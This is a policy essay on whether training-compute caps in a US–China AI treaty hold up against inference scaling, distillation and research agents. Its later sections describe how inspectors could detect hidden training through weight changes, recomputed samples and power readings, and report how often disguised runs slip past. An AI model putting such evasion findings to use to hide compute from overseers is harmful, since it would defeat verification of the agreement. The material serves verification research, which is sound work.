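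In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the exchange rate against newer models using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. Both factors fall inside the 2023 range. The data are thin because there are few public test runs for each level of training, and the training figures for closed models are estimates.

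The table applies these rates to several ratios of American to Chinese fleet size. A ratio of five is close to what large Chinese purchases of H200 chips would produce, nine is the central estimate, and thirteen is the top of the range.

| Fleet ratio | Worth in pre-training, at 3 for 10 | At the GPQA rates | At 10 for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 times | 3.2 to 4.0 times | 5 times |
| 6.5 | 2.4 times | 3.8 to 5.0 times | 6.5 times |
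| 9 | 2.9 times | 4.8 to 6.7 times | 9 times |
| 13 | 3.4 times | 6.2 to 9.2 times | 13 times |

All this assumes that both countries run the same model. If the rival's best model was trained with a tenth as much computation, it would need 14 to 25 times as many tokens to match the leader on questions like those in GPQA. Each token would take less computation, because a model with a tenth of the training computation usually has about a third as many weights. Matching the leader would therefore take five to eight times as much computation per task. If the rival also had a ninth of the chips, it would complete between a fortieth and a seventieth as many tasks at the leader's standard. The effects of a smaller fleet and a weaker model multiply, which matters if a cap leaves existing models in use and freezes the gap between them.

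### Where the gains level off

The largest recent experiments come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how agents performed with steadily larger token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, results improved by about 22% as budgets rose to 5 million.

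They also measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, timing each task by how long a skilled person would need. The best current models managed tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the relationship is smooth between those points, 6.5 times as many tokens would raise the limit from 2 hours to nearly 7.

AISI found that success on these hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A fleet 6.5 times larger allows 2.7 doublings of the budget for each task, and one nine times larger allows 3.2. Because China's chip count is uncertain, the American fleet could be seven to thirteen times larger, a range of less than one doubling. That uncertainty would matter little if both countries used their chips to give each task more tokens, but if they ran more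 copies, the estimated gap in work done would be nearly twice as large at the top of the range as at the bottom.

Researchers disagree about whether the gains from extra inference eventually stop. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period studied, and that models with more training computation scored higher at any given number of tokens. On that evidence, a cap on training still limits what a country can get from a model. Ord had suggested that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference, which would make a cap as low as MIRI's easy to get around. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus slightly weaken that worry, but that anyone setting a cap should still account for the abilities extra inference could add.

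AISI's tests of long tasks found no such plateau. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that some plateaus may come from a test's limits on time or steps.

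Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Ruiloba Portilla used mainly academic questions, and extra thinking can help only so much on a multiple-choice question. The data also covered only single runs of each test, so they could not be used to measure what repeated attempts would add. AISI's agents carried out long attacks in which they could try something, see whether it worked and try again.

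A model also has to learn during training how to use long thinking. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model it probably started from. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems by 34 percentage points, of which only 6 came from better answers at the same length and 28 came from chains of reasoning up to 30 times longer. On two other tests, longer reasoning supplied 63% and 92% of the gain. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. A low cap on post-training would therefore limit how much longer models could usefully think, and each additional chip would be worth most to the country that already had the newest models.

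### Tasks that reward extra computation

The gains are largest where a model, or a program it can run, can check whether an answer is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on one attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 44 succeeds 99% of the time. The extra attempts help only if someone or something can pick out a correct one. A computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof written in a formal language is valid, but picking out the best of 44 business strategies is much harder.

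Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying this formula to a model's average success rate overstates the benefit, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is 10% with one attempt and 45% with ten, and no number of attempts can take it past 50%, even if every answer is easy to check.

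For tasks whose answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times more inference could replace a thousand times more training. That exchange rate is close to the low end of the usual range, but it holds over a much larger increase in inference. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Programming has since become one of the main uses of AI, so the category of important tasks that are easy to check is much bigger than it looked in 2023.

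On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model AISI tried levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Ord adds that it helps most with work that takes people a long time and needs methodical reasoning. Translating a letter or answering a routine customer question needs neither, so a larger fleet helps with such work mainly by serving more people.

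Everyday mixed work falls somewhere in between. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, gives the OpenAI model's scores at five effort settings on the company's index of many tests. Astra scored 43 at the lowest setting, 52 at the next and 57 at the highest. On another version of the index, a task cost $0.82 at the lowest setting and $3.26 at the highest (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Paying four times as much gets a noticeably better result, but nearly two thirds of the improvement comes with the first step up in effort.

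Harder thinking sometimes saves computation overall. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. It shows that Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and cost $38,166 to run, while at maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. Better software raised the score more than extra effort did, without training or extra chips. When the program around the model preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort for $21,298.

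Extra inference also changes which models are worth training. Roberts and colleagues tested more than 100 small models, some from an earlier study, and concluded that a developer who expects to draw many answers should train a smaller model on far more text than is usually recommended. The smaller model is worse on each attempt but uses less compute, so it can be run many more times. A country with plenty of inference chips could use this approach to get more out of a training run just below a cap. All of the tested models had fewer than a billion weights, so applying the result to runs as large as 10^25 FLOP requires extrapolation.

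### Many agents on one job

A company can also put several agents to work on the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents got the same tools and total computation, so team members had to share a budget that a single agent had to itself. On a financial analysis task that splits neatly into parts, a team with a coordinator beat the single agent by 80.8%. On planning tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

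Teams also stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task set, because the coordination overhead exceeded the remaining possible gain. Mistakes multiplied 17-fold when agents worked without a coordinator to check them, and about fourfold with one. These rules are rough guides, since the statistical model behind them explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. Coordination software has also improved since.

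*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a later experiment in which agents built web applications together and total computation could grow with the team. Each agent used the fewest tokens when the team had about eight members. In larger teams, total token use kept rising while the gain from each added agent shrank. A country with nine times the chips therefore cannot expect to finish a given project nine times faster, but it can run nine times as many projects if it has that many to run.

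Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the computation a model uses to think harder about a task from the computation it uses because the task is longer. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. Much of a larger fleet could thus go to longer tasks, where each token is worth about as much as before, without the falling returns that come from thinking harder about a fixed task.

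### Getting more tokens from each chip

China could partly make up for its smaller fleet by serving each request more cheaply. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes several methods that Chinese developers have pushed hard because they are short of chips. They work in different ways:

- A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion at a time, so a token takes about 10 billion operations instead of 234 billion.
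- Sparse attention has the model compare each new token with a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. DeepSeek developed its own version, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted it.
- Quantization stores weights with fewer digits. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16-bit precision and half a terabyte at 4-bit. Chan notes that very low precision can make a model worse.
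- In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the gain at threefold for the writing stage and 1.6 to 2 times overall.

A training cap would restrict some of these methods more than others. Operators can usually apply quantization and speculative decoding to a finished model, and the small guessing model needs little training. Mixture-of-experts and sparse attention are part of a model's design, so adding them to a frontier model would take a new training run or at least substantial further training. Under a low cap, the models in use would mostly keep the designs they had when the cap took effect.

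This distinction matters because much of the recent fall in cost came from new models. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running a standard set of tests with the cheapest model that reached a given score. That cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average gave an absurd factor of 32,000 because one expensive early reasoning model distorted it, and leaving out the affected group gave 27. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices for a given level of ability fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

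In every case a new model, often a smaller one trained on more text, could replace an older and more expensive one. Ruiloba Portilla found that developers have made models smaller relative to the standard recipe at a rate of about 0.58 times a year. With the models fixed, only better chips and serving software would keep lowering costs, so falls of 27 or 73 times a year are not a sound basis for projecting costs under a cap.

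### Whether savings narrow the gap

An efficiency gain that reaches both countries does not change the ratio between them. If a new serving method doubled the tokens from every chip and only China had it, a ninefold American lead would shrink to 4.5-fold, then return to ninefold once American companies copied the method. They could usually do so quickly, because Chinese developers publish papers and technical reports alongside their open-weight models. American companies have become less willing to publish, according to Chan. Efficiency methods therefore spread more easily from China to the United States than in the other direction, and China would find it hard to keep a lead in efficiency.

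Evidence from 2026 suggests that American users were not running out of worthwhile uses for tokens. If they did, cheaper tokens could still narrow the gap in practice. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora as use of its coding assistant surged. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, was recently doubling roughly every month.

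Customers also pay more for the best results even as older abilities get cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than OpenAI's previous model, although it used fewer tokens.

The demand figures are much less certain than the supply figures. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if every request were fairly short, more than the roughly 5 billion that all providers were processing. For requests with very long inputs, which are typical of agents, the same chips could have produced only 500 million, while demand from programmers alone might be from 200 million to 4 billion. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends on how much work moves to agents.

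Usage seems to have plenty of room to grow. Epoch AI cites a figure of 60 trillion tokens used by Meta's 85,000 employees in one month. If a week of skilled work takes at least a billion tokens, as AISI's results suggest, that would cover at most 60,000 such jobs, less than one per employee. But past growth in usage happened while models were improving. Under a cap, models would gain the new abilities that attract new users more slowly, and savings could eventually grow faster than demand.

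For a few tasks of great importance, the size of the fleet hardly matters in either country. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Meta's monthly usage would cover two million attempts at 30 million tokens each. China could give any single problem, or thousands of them, as much computation as would help the model. Its smaller fleet becomes a handicap when millions of people and firms want long, demanding work done at the same time.

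## Whether permitted inference can produce better models

The comparison so far has held the model fixed, so a larger fleet meant only more copies or longer thinking. But developers already use inference at several stages of making a new model, and a training-only cap would still allow much of that work. The two countries could therefore compete on developing better models as well as on deployment.

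### Reinforcement learning

According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek trained R1 with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times before each update to its weights. Each attempt is called a rollout. Because every update changes the model slightly, the developer has to generate new rollouts instead of reusing old ones, as Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers.

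Most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts, in which the model generates answers, took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% when they could run to 32,000 or longer. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which built reasoning models for Cantonese, the main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 chip-hours, against 327 for all the other training. Even if the chips were H100s running at half their 8-bit speed, the main stage would have used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than the amount that requires approval under the MIRI draft.

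Rollouts take most of the time because a chip writing text spends most of its time reading memory, but a cap counts operations. By the earlier rule of thumb, writing a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six. If the developer learns from each token once, rollouts account for only a quarter of the FLOP, and counting them towards the limit raises the total for an ordinary run by only a third.

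The counting rule matters far more when a small model learns from a large model's output. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a large model whose weights stayed fixed. For each problem, the large model wrote 1,024 answers, with another 1,024 calls to judge them, before the small model's weights changed. A treaty that counted only the small model's updates would miss almost all of the computation. A drafter can close this gap by counting every run of any model whose output feeds a weight update. Ord writes that the EU's AI Act already counts inference during training as training compute.

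With that rule in place, MIRI's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training existing models would be tight. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token and learn from it. The ceiling therefore allows 125 billion tokens, which is 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each or 125,000 attempts of a million tokens each. Attempts at hard agentic tasks can easily be that long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord points out that such an attempt often ends in a pass or fail, so the model learns less than one bit from a million tokens. He estimates that this training yields around a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. At that rate, the 125,000 long attempts would yield at most 125,000 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. By Ord's figures, xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to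 post-train Grok 4, a thousand times the ceiling, without a large improvement.

Longer thinking when a model is used seems to need a much smaller increase in compute than reinforcement learning does for the same gains. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used test results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, a ninefold advantage in inference is worth an 81-fold advantage in reinforcement learning, which a low cap would forbid. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are thin, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since those models, and that it can teach a model tasks the model could not do with any amount of extra thinking. If so, the cap would hold both countries back more than Ord's estimate implies. In either case,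 reinforcement learning is the use of inference that a FLOP cap controls best, because it always requires computing a weight update.

### Synthetic data and training on longer thinking

A developer can also have an existing model write training material for a new one. The model writes many proofs or programs, an automatic check tests them, and the best go into the training data. Ord adds that a developer could also use a model to grade human-written text and throw out the poor parts. Reports suggest that OpenAI trained its o3 model partly on many runs of the earlier o1. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answers. Essays are harder, although a developer could still have a model draft, edit and rank them extensively.

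Ord expects synthetic data mainly to let developers resume scaling up pre-training, which he thinks has slowed for lack of good text. A low cap rules that out, so synthetic data could only improve the data for a run of fixed size, and neither country would need many chips to produce it. The example run from earlier, with 20 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens, is just under the 10^24 limit. If a model using 100 billion weights per token wrote all that text and discarded nine drafts in ten, it would need 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At a tenth of their 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would finish in about nine days. China could do this almost as easily as the United States. With a fleet nine times as large, American companies could discard more drafts, but each additional discard would presumably help less.

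The MIRI draft does not count the FLOP spent on generating training data, but inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse a run because of how the developer made its data. A treaty that counted that FLOP toward the limit would require records of where each text came from. Keeping those records would be a heavy burden because chatbots already write much of what people publish.

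Ord also describes a loop that could do more than either method alone. A model thinks for a long time about a problem and reaches a better answer than it could give immediately. The developer trains it to give that answer without the long thinking, and the improved model then repeats the process on new problems. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times to find better ones. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen.

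Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, its rating was 5,185, against 3,739 for the earlier version. Without search, the final network still played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

When Ord wrote in October 2025, nobody had shown the loop working for language models. He thinks it might stall early, need a larger model at each step, or work only in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Go has the advantage that its rules always determine the winner.

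A cap would cover the training in this loop but not the inference. If 1,160 rounds had to share one allowance of 10^23 FLOP, each round could train on about 140 million tokens, using the same model as before. But the draft does not add up successive runs on one model, so a company could treat each round as a new run. Of all the methods here, this loop is the strongest reason for a cumulative limit on each model and everything derived from it.

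### Distilling a rival's model

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This suits a tight FLOP budget because the model being trained gets a correction on every token of a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning may give it one pass or fail for the whole attempt. SemiAnalysis argued in June 2025 that distillation beats reinforcement learning for small models.

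American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes the small gap between the two countries' models to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that American models were six to nine months ahead and would have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation. He also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that facilitated it. On those figures, distillation has saved Chinese developers between three months and a year. Anthropic sells the models in question and campaigns for tighter controls on China, so its estimate could well be too high.

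A FLOP cap does little to limit distillation. The student's training run counts toward the cap, but the much larger run that produced the teacher took place earlier and in another country. For a student that uses 100 billion weights per token, the ceiling for existing models allows training on about 170 billion tokens, and a run that needs no approval could cover 17 billion. Inspectors might recognise a rival's answers in the data for larger runs, and the technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques. Otherwise, the only barrier is the account checks of the company that owns the teacher.

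Distillation helps whichever side has the weaker models, so it would make it easier to change the ranking that a low cap otherwise keeps in place. A student model trained with 10^23 FLOP would still probably not learn to do everything that a model trained with ten thousand times as much compute can do. Distillation also depends on the leader continuing to sell access to its models.

### Research agents and the falling cost of capability

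Permitted inference could change the outcome most through research. An agent can propose a change to a training method, write the code, test it on a small model and keep the change if it helps. Running the agent is inference, and the test is a training run too small to need approval. Any improvement it finds makes every later run under the cap more productive.

If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, a run of *C* FLOP *t* years after signing would produce the same capability as a run of *C* × 3^*t* FLOP at signing. The same factor applies to runs on the small groups of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

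| Years after signing | What a 10^24 FLOP run would have taken at signing | Chips that do the work of 16 H100s at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 0.0003 |

A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit the equivalent of a 10^27 run after a little over six years. To hold capability steady, negotiators would have to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and by then a single H100 would do more than 16 did at the start. If agents doubled the pace of discovery, so that the compute needed for a given capability fell ninefold a year, a 10^24 run would be equivalent to a 7.3 × 10^26 run after three years.

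It is uncertain how much of the threefold pace would survive a cap, because developers achieved it with no limit on the size of their experiments. Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes a lot of computing power, since more chips allow more experiments, and that discovery will depend even more on computing power as models do AI research. It makes this argument in support of export controls, but the premise is plausible and implies that a cap would slow discovery by forbidding large experiments. However, Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on computation for research and development, so a limit on each run would leave much of the research untouched.

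A cap would still allow many small experiments. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 117 chip-days on H100s. If each country used 1% of its chips for such runs, the United States could complete about 3,200 a day and China about 340.

The rapid growth in coding-agent use at OpenAI suggests that agents have also become a normal part of this work. In 2025, the independent forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited still put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033.

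### Limits on research and the objections to them

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training because of this arithmetic. Besides the steady threefold decline, Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. They also worry that someone might find a different approach to AI that needs few chips, which a limit on chips would not stop.

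The draft would sort restricted research into a controlled class, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited class, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because few people are involved. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and perhaps a few hundred who are critical to frontier development.

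Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and answer several objections. One is that governments could use centralised chips and lists of researchers to suppress their own citizens. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more, which will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. A second objection concerns free speech. The closest American precedent is the rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. No court has settled whether that rule is constitutional, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues also accept that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

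Agents weaken the enforcement plan further. Interviews and whistleblowers work because a large research project needs many people who know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. If ten people with a million agents can do what a thousand people do now, far fewer people might talk. Agents leave records of everything they wrote, and inspectors could read them if a treaty gave them the right, but that would be a control on inference, which the draft avoids.

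### Telling training from inference

Some of these gaps would close if inspectors could reliably detect a weight update, but they can't do this from outside the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, like many other industrial sites, and that the distinctive traffic of training stays on its internal network. Inspectors therefore need access to the building or instruments inside it, and the MIRI draft provides for both.

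Inspectors inside a data center can look for several signs of training besides heavy traffic between chips. One is repeated changes to the model weights in memory, which inference leaves unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates monitoring for such changes as moderately feasible and less than three years away. It rejects numerical precision as a sign because developers have trained large models with the same 8-bit numbers they use for inference.

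Inspectors can also recompute a random sample of the work that an operator declares. If 1% of that work is false, checking 300 random entries will catch at least one false one 95% of the time. A repeat run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they go. Adding the numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the order depends on how many users a chip is serving. According to *DiFR* (2025), engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware, so that a repeat run should match exactly. Where hardware and software differ, inspectors need a statistical test that tolerates small differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link into and out of a data centre that stores a coded fingerprint of the traffic, so that operators can't later rewrite the record.

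Samples test only the work that an operator declares, so researchers have tried to find undeclared work from power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the sensors built into nine models of Nvidia chip, taken during 1,404 runs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped to the power cables of one H200 to record 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used one H200 and recorded both training and permitted work, but used only the permitted work to build a detector that flagged anything that looked different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

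| Test | Ordinary work | Disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip sensors | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% caught in the hardest cases | 3.06% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% classified correctly, on models new to the detector | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule | Part of the 3% error |
| Kimpson, probe and baseline recordings | At least 99.9% of training caught | All 188 hidden episodes caught | One in 8.8 hours |
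| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% of training caught in five minutes | At worst 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day | 1% per five minutes, or 0.1% for the day-long test |

For a treaty, the rates over a long period matter most, since a forbidden run takes days or weeks. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the disguise that worked best against their meter required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same training result. A violator using it would still probably trigger an alarm within a day.

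False alarms are a bigger practical problem than they appear to be in the table. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 114,000 an hour from a million chips. A 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period would mean about three a day at each site. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large connected groups of chips that trigger them together.

The evidence also comes from small or artificial settings. Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million weights, about a six-hundredth of the 100 billion in the examples here, and depended on honest and complete recordings of the permitted work. The site meter has not been tested in a real data centre, and it detects a regular rhythm in power use that other machinery can also produce. Chip sensors help only if the operator cannot alter the readings. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that operators could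 probably get around the technical methods until substantial further research was done, and the 2026 tests are a start on that research.

Even a perfect detector that distinguished running a model from training one could not tell inspectors whether the output went to a customer, a synthetic dataset or a research project. Reinforcement learning rollouts look like ordinary customer use until the model's weights are updated. Inspectors can police reinforcement learning and the training half of the AlphaGo Zero loop fairly well, because both need weight updates, but they are much less able to police data generation, distillation and research agents.

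### Fleet size against adoption

If permitted inference did little to improve models, chips would be valuable only for serving users. A country whose AI use was limited by slow adoption would have idle chips, and a rival with fewer chips but more eager users could benefit more from AI. But if inference can substantially improve models, a country whose firms are slow to adopt AI could still use all its spare chips to run research agents that look for better methods, and its need for chips would have no obvious limit.

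The American advantage in chips would help mainly in research, where the number of agents and experiments grows with the fleet. It would matter less for other ways of improving models, because a FLOP cap holds reinforcement learning to the same total in both countries, either country can generate enough synthetic data for a capped run, and distillation favours the country that is behind.

Suppose that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the number of chips used for it, and that the United States keeps up the threefold yearly gain. With a ninth of the chips, China would progress a third as fast, gaining 3^(1/3), or 1.44-fold, a year. After three years a 10^24 run would be worth 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 3 × 10^24 in China, a ninefold gap between countries that started level. The square root is an invented figure, but any positive link between chips and discovery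 would make the gap grow every year, even if the ratio of their fleets stayed constant.

The spread of ideas would limit the gap between the two countries. If every American discovery reached China within a year, the gap could never exceed threefold. American companies publish less than they used to, so discoveries might take more than a year to reach China. Effective limits on research would shrink the gap further by slowing both countries. Faster adoption of AI would do little to close it, except by giving developers records of real work to train on within the cap.

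## Measuring how widely each country uses AI

The chips that a cap frees for inference help a country only if its people and firms have uses for them, so forecasting who gains requires measuring how widely each country uses AI. Estimates of the share of people in China who use generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, range from a sixth to a half, and which country ranks higher depends on the source.

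The two most quoted surveys of managers are a 2024 survey, summarised in SAS's *Global Market Research*, and one that the consultancy McKinsey published in March 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates use by people instead of firms, starting from data that Windows computers send to Microsoft. China's official internet statistics body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), surveys the population and published its December 2025 results in *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) compares those results with an American survey figure. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts factory robots.

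| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it (SAS, 2024) | 19% | 24% |
| Generative AI use (McKinsey, March 2025) | 56%, Greater China | 57%, North America |
| Working-age people using generative AI (Microsoft, first half of 2025) | 15.4%, about 150 million | 26.3%, about 58 million |
| The same, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |
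| People using generative AI (surveys, 2025) | 42.8%, or 602 million | 54.6% |
| Industrial robots in use (2024) | about 2.0 million | about 0.4 million |

### Surveys of firms

SAS, which sells data analysis software, hired the research company Coleman Parkes to survey 1,600 people. All of them made decisions about generative AI strategy or data analytics, according to MarTech's *China leads the world in generative AI use*. A company with someone in charge of generative AI has usually begun to use it, so 83% and 65% are probably far too high for either economy as a whole.

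The sample was also small. If each country had 100 respondents, sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 points. China's 18-point lead in use is bigger than that, but sampling error could explain the five-point American lead in full implementation. Respondents may also have interpreted "full implementation" differently.

McKinsey's near tie is between Greater China, which usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, and North America, which includes Canada. The wording of the question matters at least as much as the choice of regions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey finding that 78% of companies worldwide use any kind of AI in at least one business function. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes, gets much lower figures. Until late 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10%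 said yes. After it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to about 17%.

Figures for Chinese factories conflict in the same way. China Innovation Watch reports that the share of industrial firms using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year, based on data from the research company IDC that China's planning agency cited. But Yicai's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that CNNIC found only a little over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026. Factories are unlikely to have given up AI between the two counts, so IDC and CNNIC must have counted different firms or different uses. CNNIC's category normally means manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million. I trust the lower figure more, though it still covers anything from one inspection camera to a redesigned production line.

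### Counting people

CNNIC reported 602 million generative AI users in China in December 2025, 353 million more than a year earlier. By the end of June 2026 the total had passed 700 million, more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), though 王 (2026) notes in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* that this figure is an estimate. Microsoft's 16.3% usage rate for China in the second half of 2025 comes to about 160 million people, about a quarter of CNNIC's December total.

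Most of that gap probably comes from how Microsoft makes its estimate. Misra and colleagues multiply three numbers: the share of Microsoft users who use AI, the share of people who have a desktop computer or tablet, and a factor that scales the result up to include phones. Each step is weak for China:

- Microsoft looks for visits to a fixed list of AI tools. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists all 19, and Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, is not among them. Microsoft's own data gave DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market in 2025, which is hard to believe given how heavily people use Doubao.
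- Nearly all Chinese internet users, 99.6%, go online by phone. Only 32.5% use a desktop computer and 31.2% a laptop.
- To include phones, Microsoft assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their web browsing. It also replaces the phone factor with a regional average if a country's is unusually high.
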